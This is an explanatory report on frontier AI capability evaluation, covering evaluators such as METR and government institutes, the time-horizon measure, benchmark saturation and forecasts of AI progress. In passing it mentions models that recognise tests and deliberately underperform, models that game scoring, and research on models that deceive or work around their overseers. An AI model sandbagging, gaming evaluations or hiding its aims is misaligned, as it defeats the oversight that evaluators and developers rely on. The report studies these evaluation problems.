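# How AI capability evaluators have experienced rapid progress, and who can assess the most advanced systems

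## What capability evaluators do and how they measure AI systems

Capability evaluators systematically test what an AI system can do, such as whether it can write working software, find a security flaw, help someone make a pathogen, or carry out AI research with little supervision. They often also study what a system tends to do when left to itself, which is a separate question. Most of the field's institutions date from 2022 or later. AI companies and governments use evaluation results to decide what safeguards a frontier model needs. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

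### Who does the testing

Most testing happens inside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how a developer's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards work. These teams see every model before anyone else, often during training, and can test versions the public never gets. Third-party evaluators come in to confirm the company's claims or supply expertise it lacks.

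The best known of them is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gets access to some of their models before release when the company agrees. It has also reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the methods OpenAI used to test a model with downloadable weights.

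METR said early on that nobody should describe it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires, and nobody had formally committed to considering its findings when deciding on deployment. It aimed to develop methods that a government, a company team or another outside body could later use.

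Apollo Research, a London organisation, specialises in testing models for deception, meaning whether they can hide their aims or work around the people overseeing them. It has also tested models before release at developers' invitation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, works mostly with models already available to the public. It runs its own benchmarks and gathers other people's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, for example, that the time horizons on its site come directly from METR, so a figure that appears in both places is a single measurement.

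Two governments run the most prominent public evaluators. Britain set up its AI Security Institute after the first AI safety summit in 2023 to test the most advanced models for their capabilities and potential for misuse. The institute has had access to many of them before release, but only with the developers' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share them but had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

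The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Every major American developer was then part of voluntary testing before release. By that time the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Both countries belong to a ten-member network of government evaluators, which dropped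 "AI Safety Institutes" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) and now concentrates on the science of measurement.

### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, METR researcher David Rein explains that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until scores reach 100% or a lower maximum set by errors in the test. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish the best models or find their limits. GPQA, a set of roughly doctoral-level science questions that Rein helped to build, was close to saturation by the time of the interview. Benchmarks are easy to rerun and good for comparing models of similar strength. They favour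 work that a program can mark, which is one reason so many of them concern software. Developers can also train models on work that a program can mark, so scores may overstate how well a model performs on less tidy work.

Comparing models released years apart requires a common scale, because any single benchmark is either too easy for the newest model or too hard for the oldest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, proposed a scale called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The same scale can therefore compare GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent paragraph, with systems that complete programming tasks that take people hours.

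Neither measure shows what happens when people use the model. To find out, researchers run uplift studies, experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI help. They divide the participants or tasks at random so that they can attribute the difference to the AI. Such a study can show that a tool that scores well on benchmarks saves no time in practice, or that it lets novices do laboratory work they could not do before. These studies take time and volunteers, and they require someone to work without AI, a requirement that METR's productivity trial had trouble meeting.

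Expert surveys are the quickest evidence to collect. Researchers ask specialists, or a company's own staff, how much the AI helps them or what jobs it could take over. Surveys can cover work for which no test exists, and can include people who use unreleased models every day. But the answers are beliefs, which can be wrong. Rein's interviewer pointed to an earlier METR study in which open-source developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them.

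### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

If a model completes a task once, without cheating, it can do that task. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability or have refused, or the testers may have given it a clumsy prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which becomes more likely as models get better at telling when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

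Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They test it on a small development set of tasks and adjust the set-up until they have dealt with failures unrelated to ability. Then they run six independent attempts at every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and check whether it had enough tokens (the units in which models read and write text) to finish. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and an unreleased model requires extra work on access controls and unfamiliar software.

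Evaluators do all this mainly to establish an upper bound, which is a claim, backed by evidence, that a model cannot do more than a stated amount. Companies' safety policies came to depend on such claims. METR had prototyped the idea that a developer should scale its safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers adopted policies along those lines. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability and commits to stronger protections once a model has it. To release a model under its existing protections, the company must then argue that the model falls short of that threshold.

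For some years, the easiest way to argue that a model was safe was to show that it lacked the ability to do serious harm. If a few weeks of tests showed that a model could not work independently for an hour, nobody needed to settle whether it had bad intentions or whether untried safeguards would hold. This argument stops working before models pass every test, because a score of 95% is strong evidence of what a model can do but almost no evidence of where its abilities stop. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task suite has too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models to fail.

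### The time horizon, exactly

METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. This measured human performance is called the human baseline. The original suite had 170 tasks. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to rewrite a financial testing program to run about thirty times faster. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no baseline.

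Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to the model's success against the logarithm of the human task time:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h / t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so P is one half whatever the value of b. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would change only the value of b. Each model gets its own h and b, chosen to make its observed passes and failures most likely. According to METR (2026), the fit divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of similar tasks in its family, so sixteen near-copies count as much as four unrelated tasks.

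If a hypothetical model has h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6, then for a two-hour task h/t is one half and its base-2 logarithm is −1, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. For a four-hour task, P is about 23%. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so b · log2(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. That makes h/t about 5 and t about 12 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore one hour or about 12 minutes, depending on whether the user wants 50% or 80% reliability. The gap is similar for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons in the original paper.

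The horizon measures how long a task would take a person. People often take it for the length of time a model can work alone, a reading METR rejects. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

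Measured time horizons also depend on who sets the human baselines, and those people are new to each task. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. Horizons vary even more between types of task. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

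This partly answers a question Epoch AI raised when the best horizons were about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, so why were people still writing them? Part of the answer is that METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further, calling the tasks contrived and the human testers a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. These objections seriously weaken confidence in any single figure. METR's own error bars are also wide. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

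Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. Horizons in the original paper ran from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months, and a constant error would shift every model's horizon without changing that rate. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. METR has human baselines for few of its longest tasks, and the same author conceded that consistently misjudging their length could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

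### Skill, access and independence

An evaluator's credibility depends on its skill, access and independence, which are easily confused. Skill is the ability to build tests that are hard enough for the model, elicit its best work, and recognise a good answer. Recognising a good answer becomes difficult once the model outperforms the evaluator in the subject. Access covers which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and with what information about its training and use. Independence depends on who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, and who can block publication of the results.

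Brundage (2026) and co-authors at 27 other institutions found that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes in its summary of Brundage's study that independent auditors can usually query only the public version of a model and rarely see training data or code. Company teams see everything but lack independence. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

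The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI companies currently choose their own outside evaluators, so using an outsider does not guarantee independence. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it relies on those companies for access and large amounts of free model use. Government evaluators answer to political officials. The American center gained access to all the major developers' models, then stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing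 framework, despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit that sued for them.

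## METR's task suite runs out of hard tasks

The 170 tasks in METR's March 2025 study were hard enough for any model then available. The best model had a horizon of about an hour, while 14 of the tasks take people eight hours or more. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, explained in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that the team made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create and it had already spent more than $150,000.

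By December 2025 the suite was running short of hard tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval was more than four times METR's estimate.

### The January 2026 revision

At the end of January METR switched to a larger suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, one fewer than in the old suite, and METR used estimates for the other 26. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack a valid human measurement.

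The estimates of task length can be rough. abstractapplic, who wrote one of the original tasks, noticed that METR's data listed its easy version at 18 hours and its hard one at 10. METR later checked such estimates against measured times and concluded that about 80% fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. For a single person's timed attempt, the factor is about three.

The revision helped at first, as the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, while its estimated horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes. But the new tasks also changed the measured speed of progress. The table gives METR's doubling times for each suite and the yearly growth they imply. For example, a doubling time of 88.6 days means 4.1 doublings a year, or roughly 17-fold growth.

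| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold on both |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Among the models it retested, estimated horizons fell for the older ones and rose for the newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Progress looks faster after 2024 on both suites, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR included.

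### Claude Opus 4.6

On February 20, three weeks after the revision, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. The model's horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which revisits a January forecast that already looked much too low.

As METR's suite saturates, the estimate can keep rising, but the interval around it becomes very wide. On most other benchmarks, scores bunch together near the top. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

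The reason is that METR defines the horizon as the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and tasks that a model nearly always completes reveal little about where that point is. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and another hundred tasks like them would add little information. Longer tasks are more useful, especially those the model sometimes fails. If a model fails most tasks longer than two hours, those failures pull the curve down, and it has to cross 50% somewhere near two hours. Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen tasks in the suite. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are very few failures to pull the curve down at the long end.

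METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. A program draws a new suite at random from the existing one, so that some tasks appear more than once and others are left out, then fits the curve again. The program repeats these steps many times, and the 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose a model fails 100 of the 228 tasks. About 95% of the redrawn suites will contain between 85 and 115 failures, and the crossing point will stay roughly where it was. If the model fails only 12 tasks, the same share will contain between 5 and 19 failures. The model looks fairly limited in a suite with 19 failures, but in one with 5 it completes nearly everything, and the curve may not cross 50% until well past the longest task. This is how a suite with no task over 30 hours can produce an upper end of 66 hours. METR redraws whole families of similar tasks first, which makes the swings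 larger than in this example. The lower end stays closer to the estimate because the model's many successes on tasks of a few hours keep the curve from falling too early.

A single task can therefore change the estimate a great deal. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. Becker remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, which was probably METR's figure before March 3, when it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models.

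The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. That is nearly eleven months of progress at the new suite's post-2024 rate of about 89 days per doubling, and more than two years at the long-run rate of seven months. The lower end matches METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Taken alone, the interval is therefore compatible with anything from almost no improvement over that estimate to most of a year's improvement. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

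The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis, as METR showed in March 2026. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which test machine-learning research. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

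A model's measured horizon can even fall when the model becomes more reliable on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

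Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave recent models lower 50% horizons, though still within the published intervals. Correcting errors in the human times would probably lower the horizons too, because the tasks with the longest recorded times likely include many whose times are too high. This correction might take 25–40% off Opus 4.6's horizon, but METR considers it very uncertain.

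METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the new suite as nearly saturated. On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. That limit is only about half the length of the longest tasks, presumably because a sound estimate needs a fair number of tasks both shorter and longer than it. Mythos was the last model on METR's original chart.

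### The critics and the human times

Nathan Witkin, whose critique appeared in Transformer, thinks the chart is beyond repair, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. A program marks every task, very few tasks punish a single mistake, and hardly anything changes unless the model changes it. METR had scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work hard, and no model it tested in 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. That success rate would not have stayed low for long, because a model that fails only a dozen or so tasks in the whole suite must be completing most of the messy ones too. The objection still matters for anyone who wants to know what a 12-hour horizon means in an office.

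Witkin considers the human times a worse problem. METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and collected about three successful attempts per task in HCAST, the set that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. It paid by the hour, so slower work earned more, and the bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task. METR also treats the human times as exact when it calculates its intervals.

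Witkin argues that the error in the human times probably grows with task length, which would make the true trend slower than the measured one. A specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time, while very short tasks can't get much shorter. If the times were off by the same factor at every length, the doubling time would not change.

How much slower the trend becomes depends on the period. In a general reply to critics, written for METR in January 2026, Kwa pointed out that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If the times for the longest tasks are five times too long and those for the shortest are right, the span shrinks by 2.3 doublings. The long-run trend would still hold, but its doubling time would rise from seven months to about eight and a half.

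The same error would distort the recent trend far more. On the new suite, horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a 64-fold increase, or six doublings. Removing 2.3 of those doublings would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 145 days. METR has too few measured times for the longest tasks to rule out such an error, and much of the apparent acceleration depends on those tasks.

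*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range that contained just 14 of METR's tasks. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. Solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon noticeably. The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves gave an exponential trend too. The employee thought the trend arose because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate.

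Another commenter noted that o3 scored about 66% on the tasks and Opus 4.5 about 75%, a modest difference in score but a threefold difference in time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two statisticians do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

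Kwa accepts many of the limitations. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. He stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the paper's projection that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about 2030.

The claim about the slope is the stronger of the two. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible trends to the new suite's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but diverged sharply afterwards. If Opus 4.6's horizon really was 12 hours, reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings, which is about eleven months at the post-2024 rate and a little over two years if the horizon doubles every seven months. At either rate, models would reach 167 hours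 well before 2030.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) is the most direct check on the human times. It treated each human time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons' intervals widened by 14%, far less than Witkin's argument would suggest. Individual horizons were less robust than the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

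ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short and progress has been faster than the chart shows, which is the opposite of what Witkin suspects. For now, the evidence supports the long-run trend much better than it supports any single model's time horizon.

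### Why harder tests arrive late

More long tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive. For 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each task, the timing alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which Chan thought would easily cost more than a million dollars. That is over $300 an hour. METR's earlier testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus hourly bonuses of $25 to $150, and at those rates the work would cost $240,000 to $800,000. Failed attempts would add to the cost, since METR averages only the successful ones. Lee calculated that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubted that many experienced programmers would set aside weeks for one.

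The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Someone has to write each task, check it and build a way to score it before anyone can be timed on it, and a 32-hour task then fills most of a tester's working week. Horizons have recently been doubling about every three months, so if 50 such tasks raised METR's reliable limit from 16 hours to 32, that would cover only about three more months of progress. METR and Epoch AI tried another approach with MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks models to rebuild existing programs, some of which might take an engineer weeks. According to Chan, models had partly saturated it while it was still in development.

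Testing each model adds another one to two weeks. When METR published its Mythos result in May, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A two-week delay hardly affects the chart, because horizons grow by about 12% in that time at the recent rate. The delay matters much more to a company that wants the result before it releases a model.

The problem extends beyond METR. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared the usual kind of reasoning benchmark obsolete. Such a benchmark requires text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours, better than AI can. Epoch AI advises dropping at least one of these requirements. For instance, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40% in May 2026.

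Other benchmarks could use mathematical problems that no human has solved, or work that experts already judge, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. Epoch AI expects all of these benchmarks to take more time and money than earlier ones. Those that are harder to grade also need qualified people to mark the answers, and finding them is slow.

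Chan expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Anthropic had already run into this problem with Opus 4.6, which reached the top of the relevant tests, so the company surveyed its own researchers. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports further evaluations of public models. Harder tests can restore an upper bound only while models still lack the dangerous ability. Chan adds that if AI keeps improving, an accurate test will eventually show that models have it.

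## An evaluator's forecast overtaken within weeks

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, though not on the team that runs its capability evaluations. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. On March 5, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours.

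The January forecast was reasonable given the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two more doublings would have brought the record to about 19 hours. Nobody knew whether the faster pace of recent models would last, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours. Cotra had little reason to go higher, because the previous forecasts, for 2025, had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, although they had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

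### The evidence from Opus 4.6

METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the interval was so wide that Cotra did not take the number literally and looked at individual tasks instead. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. METR's count of 31 long tasks presumably includes other kinds of work and tasks of exactly eight hours.

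Opus 4.6 had six attempts at each task, so solving 14 of the 19 at least once did not require a high success rate. A model with a one-in-five chance on every attempt would solve about that many. Opus 4.6 must have done better than one in five on average, since it solved four tasks reliably. If "reliably" means on all six attempts, its average success rate across the 19 tasks was between 30% and 65%, which is about what one would expect from a 12-hour horizon. The five tasks it never solved are more informative, because they show how little of the suite remained to test the next model.

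Cotra also pointed to projects outside the suite, in which AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and ported a large game. Each would take people many weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than most people expected from models with horizons of a few hours. These projects came with unusually precise specifications, while METR's tasks leave more for the model to work out. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such precisely specified work.

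Finally, ten months of the year remained, and a 24-hour horizon was only one doubling away. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by December at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, or about 130 hours at the post-2024 rate of one every 89 days. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, it would reach about 14 hours at the slower rate or 57 at the faster one. The January median could still be right, but only if Opus 4.6 was weaker than METR estimated and progress also slowed to roughly the long-run rate.

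Opus 4.6 also affected a bigger forecast of Cotra's. In January Cotra had given a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. Several other forecasters thought this was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, Cotra again thought 10% was about right, because for the first time no solid trend ruled out that outcome. Cotra still thought it was much more likely to happen in the following three to five years, since models remained worse than people at research judgement.

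### Why a long project may not need a long horizon

Cotra also wondered whether time horizons would stay meaningful beyond a few weeks, because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game that takes a day to write divides a little better, but its parts still affect one another. On a month-long project, people often gain from writing a design document and splitting up the work, and they nearly always do so on projects of several person-years. A school test with a hundred questions may last 50 minutes, but each question takes only thirty seconds. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are similarly made up of pieces that take a few weeks each.

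In the extreme case, a model that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and with good written records no copy would need to keep track of the whole project. The measured horizon might then jump from two weeks to several years with little change in the model's underlying ability.

One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to finish it. This makes little difference for tasks of up to about 20 hours, because extra people hardly help, but the two measures can differ for longer work. If a team could finish a 1,000-hour project in 150 hours, a model that could handle anything a team does in 150 hours would have a horizon of 1,000 hours on METR's scale.

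Cotra doubts that projects can be divided this well. People on a big project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that their task lists don't fully capture. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers could do without that sense might take two months. And if a project has ten pieces that must all succeed, a model needs about a 93% chance on each piece for an even chance overall, and its 93% horizon will be far shorter than its 50% horizon. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether agents can find and fix their own mistakes.

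Other forecasters who relied on METR's chart developed a similar worry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to that point. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

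### Greenblatt's two corrections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier overestimated the pace of progress. At the start of 2025 Greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps enough for an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 historically, so progress sped up much less than Greenblatt had thought possible.

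In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt also predicted that AI's time horizon would double roughly every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

This correction went too far. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. By March 2026, Greenblatt put the probability of the same event at a bit below 30%, higher than before the cut.

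Greenblatt's clearest mistake was about software that is cheap and easy to check and needs few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such work to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the ratio at around 20, and possibly well above 100. An agent doing this work can write its own tests and keep changing the program until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision.

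Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. After one or two hours of written guidance, plus occasional reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research task that required good ideas, they made only a few days' to just over a week's progress. Greenblatt did not reveal the tasks, so nobody else can check these estimates. If they are roughly right, Cotra's argument works well for projects with a cheap and reliable test of success. Much AI research has no such test, because experiments are expensive and judging the results takes skill.

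### What the 27-hour reading settles

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a different and harder set of tasks. At first sight, Cotra's January forecast seems nearly perfect and the March guess about four times too high.

But the two forecasts were about different things. In January Cotra predicted the longest horizon METR would report, knowing that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours. Cotra expected the new tasks to change the measure somewhat but set that aside. The 27-hour figure is close to the median of the January forecast, and METR could still report a higher number before the year ends. The March guess was about horizons on the kind of software tasks in the old suite, if anyone could measure them, and the old suite can't measure horizons that long.

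The new reading also fits badly with the old one. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is only 1.2 doublings, or about one every eight months, but METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 68 hours by November. One explanation is that the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length. Another is that METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was too high. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the same pace would give about 30 hours in November, close to the actual reading. Both explanations may be partly true, since most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the Opus 4.6 figure.

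Errors in the human times probably aren't large enough by themselves to make the March guess correct. Adjusting 27 hours by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for the old suite gives about 12 or 62 hours. A difference in the type of task could easily matter more, as Greenblatt's factor of 20 suggests. To convert between the scales, evaluators would need to test the same model on both sets of tasks, preferably an older model that still fails a fair number of the old ones. For example, if Opus 4.6 had a 3-hour horizon on the new tasks, 27 hours on them would correspond to about 108 hours on the old ones.

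In March, Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build similar tasks hard enough to measure the agents. METR later found checkable tasks of about that length on which the best public models fail nearly half the time. Because METR needed a harder set of tasks to do this, the result neither confirms nor refutes the guess of over 100 hours on the old kind of task.

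### Ho's test on Ho's own job

GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark built from real job tasks, but AI's effect on the economy remained small. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wanted evidence closer to ordinary work, so Ho took three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. Epoch AI published the results on February 6, 2026, in *How close is AI to taking my job?*

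The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Next, Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Ho would still have preferred to start from scratch. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

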